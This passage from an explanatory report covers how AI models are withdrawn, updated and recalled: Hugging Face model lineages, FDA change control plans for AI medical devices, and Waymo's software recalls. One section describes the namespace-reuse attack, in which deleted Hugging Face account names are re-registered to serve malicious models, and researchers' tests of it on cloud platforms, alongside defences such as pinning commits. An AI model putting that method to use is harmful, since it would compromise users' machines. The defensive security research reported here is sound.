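*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), the largest study of these families, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One base model from IBM had 146 known descendants over five generations. The real families are probably larger, because the study relied on uploaders' tags to identify descendants.

About 67% of the models had a model card, the document that describes a model's training, uses and limits. A derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards labelled as automatically generated. A warning on the original card can therefore be missing from the card of a model derived directly from it.

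*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 7% of model downloads go to models two or more derivations away from a base model. If Stable Diffusion follows this pattern, a recall that reached the base model and its direct descendants would cover most downloads, even if no one had a complete record of the model's descendants.

Updates to a model's page often don't change the model itself. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* (2025) found that changes on Hugging Face mainly concern documentation, such as licences and citations. These changes overlapped little with those in the developers' own code repositories. A user who watches only one of the two places can miss a correction in the other.

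Projects that use models seldom replace them. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, examined 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects. The set of models a project used changed in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next (about one in seven), a third as often as its set of ordinary software libraries. Projects mostly added new models and kept the old ones, so a withdrawn model may stay in a product long after the product's developers have started using a better one.

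Projects don't always stop using a model after a warning. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged by January 2026 and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) named in the code of at least one open-source project. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned descendants and appeared in more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face.

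One of them, a small model that classifies text as positive or negative, had been downloaded more than 655,000 times. It appeared in 449 projects, five of which included it in ready-made software images. Removing the model from the hub would leave those images unchanged.

A flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious, since the database also lists models for using file formats that can run hidden code. The study also has no count from before the warnings, so it can't show whether they reduced use. But Nguyen and colleagues found no checks of a model's origin in the recurring code patterns they examined.

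### When someone else takes over a deleted name

Withdrawing a model can also create a danger. Programs usually fetch models from Hugging Face using an address made up of the account name and the model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name and upload a different model to the old address. Programs that still use that address then download the new owner's files.

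If the original model has disappeared, the program stops working, and someone may notice. The danger is harder to spot if the owner moved the model to another account before deleting the old account, because Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and the program keeps working. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirect ends and the same request fetches the stranger's model, with no outage in between.

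Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both cloud services offered models whose original owners had deleted their accounts. For each test, they registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model with hidden code under it. When they deployed the models through the cloud services, the code gave them access to the machines running the models. They then removed the hidden code.

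They also found thousands of vulnerable open-source projects, but reported no attacks by criminals. After they told Google about the problem in February 2025, the company began checking daily for models whose owners had disappeared and blocking their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September that the wider risk remained.

An inactive account does not create this opening. Hugging Face stated in *Claiming inactive username*, a thread on its forum, that it neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names. But deletions are common on the site. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) counted 5,069 deleted applications in 30 days in spring 2025. It also found nine outside websites that still displayed deleted applications whose addresses an attacker could take over.

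In June 2026, nearly two years after Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, Xinference's documentation for *stable-diffusion-v1.5* still gave Runway's old address. It is unclear whether Runway ever gave up the account name. If it did, someone else could register the name and supply a different model to software that still uses the address.

Users can protect themselves by pinning a model to a commit, a saved state of its files with an identifier computed from their contents. A new owner can reuse the model's name but cannot give different files the same identifier, so the download fails. A local copy protects users further because the program no longer has to contact the hub. Users should scan the model before copying it, because the copy will include any malicious code.

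Owners can avoid the problem by keeping the account after they remove a model. This takes almost no effort and leaves them a place to post warnings.

### What the developer can still do

A developer can't recall an open-weight model from people who want to keep it, but many users would probably stop using a defective model if they knew about the defect and had a replacement. When Runway deleted its page, it also gave up the best place to inform them. It could have removed the weights and left a notice explaining the problem, listing known descendants and recommending a safer model. Automated downloads would still have failed, but the people running them would have found an explanation.

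A corrected release is more useful than a notice alone, but it takes far more work for a model than for a dataset. LAION's users could delete entries from a list, but a model has no separate entry for each training image, so its developer has to retrain it or try a less certain repair, such as unlearning. Training the first Stable Diffusion versions took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to the model card. Everyone who had fine-tuned the old model would then have to redo their fine-tuning on the new one, which gives them a reason to keep using the old one.

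The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. Enforcing this would mean finding the users, and derived models do not always keep the original terms. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of 320,065 derived models had a different licence from their parent model, usually a looser one. A developer could sue a company over such a change, but in practice could not pursue an anonymous user.

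Hubs can act quickly on removal requests when the harm is clear. Hugging Face removed a malicious model within two days of a report, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026). The model contained code that gave an attacker control of the user's machine.

Hugging Face was more cautious in an earlier dispute over the rights to Stable Diffusion 1.5. In *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on Runway's page, it labelled the model as disputed, waited for a formal legal request and asked Runway and Stability AI to explain themselves publicly. This approach protects uploaders from unfounded complaints, but it leaves a model online while the parties argue.

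A request that one hub remove a model does not bind other hubs. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media found that users were uploading some of them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", which hid their purpose. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, gave 404 Media a spreadsheet of the deleted models that included their hashes. Another hub could use those hashes to find identical files.

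It is also worth asking hosting companies to withdraw the model, because each can remove it for all its customers at once. DeepInfra, which runs models for customers, still had a page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in September 2025.

### What users gain from holding a copy

The developer's lack of control over copies also protects users. OpenAI's customers had to stop using GPT-4o when the company retired it, and Kim found products that broke when their hosted models disappeared. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it after an unwanted update, a price increase or the developer's bankruptcy. A researcher can also repeat an old experiment with the same weights.

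Users can also repair their copies by adding a filter or training the model further, without waiting for the developer to agree there is a problem. The Lucid conversion was available in 2026, four years after the model's release and two years after Runway withdrew it. Runway had no part in that work. Under European Union law, anyone who modifies a model may take on duties of their own.

Keeping the weights does not guarantee a working system. *Bolo* (2026) collected records of 2.25 million models on Hugging Face and tried to run the more popular ones with the site's standard code, but many failed with errors. Users who want to preserve a model therefore also need to keep software versions that can run it, which means keeping any flaws in those versions.

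These benefits are strongest when the person who keeps the model also bears the risk. A company whose old model misreads invoices will lose money, so it has a good reason to replace it. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the harm falls on children, who have no say in whether anyone keeps a copy, and people who want to make abuse imagery have no reason to delete theirs.

Checks before release matter most for defects like this. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends comparing images with lists of known abuse material when assembling a dataset. LAION had used its own filters before releasing LAION-5B, but some links to abuse material got through. LAION now recommends that anyone building such a dataset first obtain hash lists from child protection organisations.

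## Medical devices: updates approved in advance

Unlike Stable Diffusion's developers, makers of AI medical devices can usually reach their users, which are hospitals, but they can't change a device as freely as OpenAI changed GPT-4o. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI devices before sale and usually has to review significant changes too. Since 2022, the law has let makers submit a plan for some future changes and get them approved in advance. Few devices have such a plan, and even when one does, hospitals and doctors have to cope with each update when it arrives.

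### Why an approved model may need to change

The FDA authorises a device based on tests of one particular version. Most AI devices take a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of 2025 had taken this route.

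After that, the model stays the same while the hospital around it changes. A new scanner might produce sharper images, or doctors might start ordering scans for milder cases. Engineers call this change in the incoming data "drift". It makes the model give more wrong answers without triggering an error message.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model from the software company Epic that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The COVID-19 pandemic had suddenly changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the model was raising too many false alarms, as Finlayson and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021.

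An AI device can also be less accurate than expected from the first day of use. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review in the journal *Healthcare*, which found that even AI programs with strong results before sale "frequently" do worse in varied real-world settings. Monitoring for drift would not reveal this gap between test and clinical performance unless someone had first measured how the model performed on the hospital's own patients.

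Retraining on recent cases may restore lost accuracy, but it also produces a model the FDA has not reviewed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency generally requires a further submission when a device already on sale has to change. The consultancy Innolitics puts the median time to clearance for AI devices at 142 days in its *2025 Year in Review*. A hospital could therefore spend almost five months using the worse model after the manufacturer had a better one ready.

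### The three parts of a plan

The FDA can authorise updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which it proposed in 2019 and Congress wrote into law in 2022. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA authorises both together. The maker can then carry out the listed changes without another submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain, and the August 2025 reissue keeps them.

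The plan begins by describing the modifications. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes the maker can test, such as better accuracy from retraining or compatibility with more scanner models. The description also covers how often updates will come, whether software or people will apply them, and whether every hospital gets the same version. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

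The modification protocol comes next and sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The maker must set the passing score in advance and keep the test cases away from the people developing the model. If the new version fails because of the change itself, the maker records the failure and does not release that version.

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the previous version and the original. If a maker compared each version only with the previous one, and accepted a loss of up to two percentage points each time, the device could pass every test and still be ten points worse after five updates than the version the FDA reviewed.

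The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and then of all the changes together. Two changes that are harmless separately might cause harm when combined. For example, a model retrained to raise fewer false alarms might miss more cases on a newly added scanner.

The guidance is not binding, but if a maker departs from an authorised plan, the FDA generally regards the resulting device as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship across state lines.

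### A model that checks feeding tubes

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that reads chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. A tube that ends up in the lung instead of the stomach can be dangerous, so the program moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's queue. The maker's plan covers retraining the model to raise its sensitivity (the share of misplaced tubes it detects) and extending the program to more types of X-ray machine.

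Suppose the original program detects 85% of misplaced tubes and the plan sets a target of 90%. The maker collects new images, retrains the model as the protocol describes and reaches the target. It also shows that the program works equally well on the additional machines. The maker can then update the instructions, tell users and release the new version without going back to the FDA.

The maker then uses the same images to train the model to recognise a pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but it needs a new submission because the plan doesn't cover it. The FDA has never considered what happens when this program misses a pneumothorax, and the program's accuracy at finding tubes doesn't show how serious that would be.

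A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the maker cannot follow the protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The maker then needs a new submission, even though the plan listed the retraining.

Plans approved in advance suit gradual improvements better than unexpected new abilities. The FDA describes a patient monitor whose maker retrains the model to reduce false alarms and finds that it can also predict a dangerous decline before it starts. The maker may not advertise this ability until the FDA has reviewed it. This delays something useful, but the caution seems justified because the maker's tests were not designed to check predictions.

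### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve, from the American company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a plan for updating it. Version 1 used only the scan, while version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath). If any of these is missing, the program reverts to version 1.

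Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom it correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

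The improvement is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. Version 2 had to meet the same minimum standards as the original device, identifying more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly ruling out more than 80% of those without it. Testing also had to show that it was no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. It met both requirements. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which gives them an interest in the result, but they report the uncertainty plainly.

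The two versions disagreed about ten patients. The published rates imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's mistakes and got two patients wrong whom version 1 had right. Those two errors would matter to the patients concerned, but the change is small compared with the language model updates that Xu and Wu studied.

Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison fair and cost much less than a new clinical study. The test can show that version 2 is no worse on those patients. But their records date from 2005 to 2018, so it can't show how well either version performs with today's scanners and patients. A plan can therefore work as intended without addressing drift, unless the protocol also requires recent test cases.

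### How many devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices they found, 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

The share of AI devices with such plans seems to be rising. Innolitics, a consultancy, counted plans for 30 (10%) of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025. Its *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found plans mentioned in the records of 12 (14%) of the 86 devices authorised from April to June. Innolitics may count plans differently from Dabek and colleagues, which makes the trend less certain.

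Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and write that the barriers remain unidentified. One likely barrier is that a maker has to know what it will want to change, and how it will test the change, before it has sold the device. The extra work also comes when the maker most wants a quick clearance.

Makers can still change a device that has no plan. They can make minor changes without the FDA's permission as long as they document them. For larger changes, they can use a shorter procedure called a Special 510(k). Innolitics counted 12 of these for AI devices in the same three months of 2026, some of which altered the model's outputs or the group of patients it was for. The 5.4% therefore measures how many makers planned their changes in advance, and many of the other devices may have changed too.

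### Security patches for connected devices

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a separate part of the law, deals with vulnerabilities in "cyber devices", which broadly means devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Since 29 March 2023, makers have had to keep watching for vulnerabilities, have a process for disclosing them, issue timely patches and provide a software bill of materials, according to Censinet, a company that sells risk management software to hospitals. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, says the bill of materials should show where components came from, including open-source ones.

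The law requires device makers to fix ordinary vulnerabilities on a regular schedule and critical ones as soon as possible. Unlike CISA's directive for federal agencies, it sets no fixed number of days for a patch. The FDA explains how to prepare for this in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). Its recommendations are not binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out, though the duties in the law are.

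Security patches rarely involve change control plans. If a maker replaces a vulnerable software library and the device's results stay the same, it usually needs neither a plan nor a new submission. A weakness inside the model is harder to handle. If someone finds that a faint pattern on an X-ray makes the program overlook a misplaced tube, the maker may have to retrain the model, which could change its answers for ordinary patients. Unless the plan lists such a repair, the maker may have to wait for the FDA to review the change while the weakness is public.

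The list of components also has limits, because it does not show copied code, such as the vLLM code in SGLang, or the data the model learned from.

### What falls to the hospital

The FDA's rules for plans and patches apply to makers. Much of the remaining work falls to hospitals, especially when a device runs on their own machines:

| Task | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model | Retrains and tests it according to the plan | May test the new version on its own scans |
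| Delivering the update | Releases it and explains what changed | Schedules and installs it, unless this happens automatically |
| Security | Finds flaws, issues patches and lists components | Installs the patches and shields devices it cannot patch |
| Afterwards | Monitors accuracy and harm to patients | Reports faults and tells its staff about changes |

The FDA allows for different update arrangements. It asks makers whether an update will install itself when the device is idle or whether "users or hospital technicians" will install it manually. It also asks whether users can decline an update and whether the maker has criteria for rolling one back. For reusable equipment, it asks how someone will check after an update that safety features such as alarms still work.

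Hospitals can struggle to find time to install updates. An intensive care unit cannot switch off all its monitors at once, and an X-ray program exchanges data with the scanner, the image archive and the radiologist's screen, any of which an update might disrupt. Hospitals don't have to install updates for cloud services such as Fibresolve, but the maker can change the model for every customer on the same day.

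A hospital that runs a regression test on last month's scans may have too few cases to learn much. Suppose it has 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which show a misplaced tube. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the new version would detect 40 of those tubes instead of 45, a difference that could easily be chance. The maker is much more likely to notice such a decline because it can combine results from many hospitals, provided they report them.

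### Recalls of AI devices

The best evidence on how these devices fail comes from a 2025 study by Lee, Kramer and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum*, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them, or 6.3%. A recalled device doesn't necessarily leave the hospital, since the maker can often correct it on site.

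Those 60 devices accounted for 182 recalls, because Lee and colleagues counted each combination of a device and a recall number separately. They grouped the recalls by the cause the maker gave:

| Cause | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis or measurement | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

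The other two recalls fall in the study's remaining category, changes after the device went on sale. This count may understate the harm from updates, because an update that caused wrong diagnoses could be counted in the first row instead. The categories also don't separate faults in the model from faults in a sensor or in ordinary code.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This suggests flaws present from the start rather than slow drift. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and year of clearance, which also suggests early flaws. The 510(k) route does not require a maker to test a device on new patients. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring such tests or letting a clearance lapse if the maker does not supply confirming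 data.

The odds were also 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which accounted for 92% of the recalls but only 53% of the devices. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Larger companies may also sell more units and have more staff to detect and report faults, and the study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

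Repairs were slow, with 108 of the recalls still open at the end of the study, 20 of them after more than three years. A recall may stay open because the maker has no fix or because some hospitals have not applied it, so its open status does not show who is responsible for the delay.

The study probably misses much ordinary maintenance because it excludes software updates that makers did not label as recalls. It also had little time to follow devices cleared after 2022. The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it could not confirm the numbers, but did not say which ones it doubted. The study counts recalls and does not measure accuracy, so a model that slowly got worse without anyone noticing would appear to have no problems.

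### When the same scan gets a different answer

An update that works as planned can still cause trouble for the doctors who use the device. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine cases where a new version gives a different answer from the old one for the same input and even an expert cannot tell why. Hatherley had earlier named this problem update opacity. It differs from the usual complaint that AI models are black boxes because it concerns the change between two versions. A doctor may have learned from months of use when to trust a model without knowing how it works, and an update can make that experience misleading.

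In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a program that analyses stroke patients' brain scans and recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre or waiting. After eight months, the hospitals in its network upgrade their scanners' software, which slightly changes the images, so the program's maker retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves a little. But the program now recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients, and more of the borderline cases get a different recommendation from before.

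Four days later, a junior doctor who has not heard about the update keeps an elderly patient under observation, and the patient gets worse. The maker can show that the program stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it bought the program, but neither can show that this doctor knew about the change.

Existing rules only partly close this gap. The EU's AI Act, which Ferrario and Hatherley use as their model, requires a new assessment for a "substantial modification", but many changes below that threshold affect how a doctor should read the output. The FDA recommends telling users about changes, and Dabek and colleagues found that 74% of the plans they examined described how the maker would do so. Most of these relied on revised labels or instructions. Only a third used a notice in the program itself, where a hurried doctor would be most likely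 to see it.

### A threshold for telling doctors

Telling doctors about everything would not work either. A program may change often, and most changes make no difference to a patient. Doctors who receive constant notices will stop reading them, so the important one gets lost. Ferrario and Hatherley take this objection seriously and propose a threshold. The maker chooses a set of measures before the device goes on sale, such as accuracy and how often it gives each recommendation, and records their values when the device is installed. After each update it measures them again and calculates how far the device has moved from its starting point:

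Δ(*m*₀, *m*ₜ) > ε

Here *m*₀ is the set of measurements at installation, *m*ₜ is the same set after the update, Δ is the distance between them and ε is the threshold. If the distance is greater than the threshold, the maker informs users. The simplest distance is the sum of the differences. Suppose accuracy rises from 91% to 92%, the share of all patients recommended for transfer rises from 22% to 24%, and the share among those over 75 rises from 30% to 37%. The differences add up to 1 + 2 + 7 = 10 points, so with a threshold of six points, doctors would get a notice. If the maker tracked only accuracy, the distance would be one point and doctors would not get a notice.

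The rule therefore works only as well as the measures it relies on, and a measure can easily miss a change. Versions 1 and 2 of Fibresolve each flagged 63 of the 300 patients, so the rate of positive results stayed the same even though ten patients got a different answer. Counting changed answers on a fixed set of cases would have revealed this.

Measuring change from the original version also causes problems. Once a device has moved past the threshold, every later update, however small, triggers another notice until the device moves back within it. If an update restores the original behaviour, the distance falls to zero and doctors get no notice, although they have just got used to the changed version. Measuring from the last version that users were told about would avoid both problems.

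Ferrario and Hatherley want the notice to be short. In the stroke program, a banner would tell doctors that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, and doctors could open a summary with one tap. Managers and auditors would get fuller records, and the hospital would confirm that it had received the information. If the maker decided a change was too small to mention, that decision would be on record for later review.

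A doctor can learn from a banner what has changed in general, but not why this patient's recommendation is different. Ferrario and Hatherley accept this limit because they think a doctor needs only enough understanding to act sensibly, not a full account of how the model works. That standard is reasonable for someone with minutes to decide, but it means their proposal makes update opacity less dangerous without removing it.

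Even with a threshold for each device, staff can receive too many notices. A hospital with 40 AI programs that each cross their threshold four times a year would issue 160 notices, about three a week. Most would concern only one department, but emergency doctors use many departments' tools. The maker also has a reason to set the threshold high, since frequent notices make a product look unstable. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measures and thresholds to each field of medicine, and call for experiments on how different kinds of notice affect how people use these systems.

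## Waymo: recalls when one company builds and operates the fleet

Makers of AI medical devices depend on hospitals to install many of their updates and pass on warnings. But Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, develops the driving software, owns the cars, runs them as driverless taxis and installs every update itself. It has issued at least eight safety recalls since 2024, and none required passengers to do anything. Similar incidents occurred after two of the recalls, even though Waymo had updated every affected car.

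### How a software recall works

An American vehicle maker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The report, known as a Part 573 report, covers the defect and its danger, the number of vehicles affected, how the maker learned of the problem, and the remedy. For ordinary cars, the maker then writes to the owners, who usually take their cars to a dealer. In a standard letter, NHTSA also requires the maker to file eight quarterly progress reports and forbids it to sell the defective product until it is fixed.

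A recall is a formal declaration of a defect and a duty to remedy it, and it doesn't require anyone to return the product. In Waymo's case, the recalled product is the automated driving system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers every car that ran Waymo's software between the releases of 20 August and 5 November 2025. It lists all 3,067 cars as having the defect, because they all ran the same faulty code.

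Waymo has no outside owners to notify, so it can repair its fleet before filing a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with chains and gates. Waymo finished installing the fix in December 2024 and filed the report in May 2025 to meet its reporting obligations.

Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June 2026 recall as the fleet's sixth. The first two, in 2024, followed collisions with a towed pickup truck and a telephone pole. The later ones were:

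| Recall | Defect | Vehicles | First reported event | Fixed in all cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | December 2022 | 26 December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Driving on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| April 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Restricted the same day; no final fix when filed |
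| June 2026 | Driving into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | No fix by 30 November |
| November 2026 | Mishandling police hand signals | 4,488 | A collision, date not reported | 6 November 2026 |

The details of the first four recalls come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA. Details of the two November recalls come from press reports, including *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

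### The school bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

The fault came from two parts of the software that worked badly together. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had not caused the problem until the August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o also combined changes that had looked harmless when tested separately.

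According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, most cars received the new release in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it before the stop arm had gone back in. Waymo's monitoring recorded the event, but the company only later identified it as the first known case. Its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such incidents. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal update schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November.

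Waymo finished the repair 56 days after the first known case. The committee decided on the fix after 38 days, and installation took only 12. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that Waymo claimed the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

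### Violations after the update

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Opening a query does not establish that the remedy was inadequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had repaired every car. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public.

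The update may have reduced incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished the repair, while NHTSA had much longer to collect reports afterwards. If there were 20 violations in those two months and 30 in the following six, most would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had halved. A fair comparison would also need the number of times the cars encountered a stopped bus, which Waymo is in the best position to count.

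St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026. This is encouraging because the period includes the start of a new school year, but it also includes the summer holidays, and not every violation leads to a citation.

One violation after the update had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms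 were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

The repair may have worked as intended here, because the car stopped and waited. The remote assistant made the mistake, so a test that only replayed the encounters from September would have missed it. Waymo had repaired one cause of a dangerous behaviour, but children need protection from it whatever the cause. The test has to cover the whole service, including the staff who advise the cars.

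Testing the fix would also require about 3,000 independent encounters with stopped buses, all without a violation, for Waymo to be 95% confident that its cars pass fewer than one in 1,000. This estimate uses the same rule that applies to attacks on language models. A later update could make the result outdated, since the original fault came from a change to a different part of the software. Waymo reported "successful validation" of the fix in its filing but did not describe the tests.

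### Restricting where the cars can drive

When Waymo has no fix for a defect, it can keep its cars away from situations where the defect is dangerous. An automated system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times in which it may drive. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve changes to this domain. Waymo reported in November 2025 that the DMV had approved a wider one.

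On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove into it at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that Waymo changed its weather controls and maps the same day to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. NHTSA recorded this as an interim remedy and required Waymo to amend its report to describe the final one. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on 4 April, so an earlier restriction might have prevented the 20 April incident.

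Taking an exposed Ray cluster off the internet similarly leaves the flaw in place but makes it much harder to trigger. Restricting service means the cars can carry fewer passengers. Waymo also has to predict where the danger will arise, which is easier for floods than for school buses, which stop on ordinary streets all over a city. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. That would not have covered bus stops farther away.

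Waymo restricted freeway driving twice in spring 2026. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo lifted the first restriction after improving the cars' awareness of closures, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributed this to software that prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It took the cars off freeways again the next day.

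Waymo submitted *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to NHTSA on 17 June and promised to update the report once it had deployed a remedy. According to the amended version, installation began on 16 June and freeway driving started to resume on 25 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one.

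Waymo prepared for freeways before offering rides on them. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how the company simulated situations, varied the behaviour of the cars and other road users, and worked out procedures with the California Highway Patrol. The 13 incidents in April and May suggest that these preparations did not cover enough of the ways a road crew can close a lane.

### The two recalls and the freeway ban of November 2026

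More cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The day after that, a car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were holding back traffic.

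On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, both for carrying passengers and for testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The DMV acted because the incidents had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The ban remains until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

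Waymo then chose to pause freeway rides elsewhere too. It had offered them in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It is still testing on freeways with trained specialists (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026).

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy. Its cars are staying off freeways for now. The second followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer directing traffic, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished installing the fix 13 days before it filed that recall.

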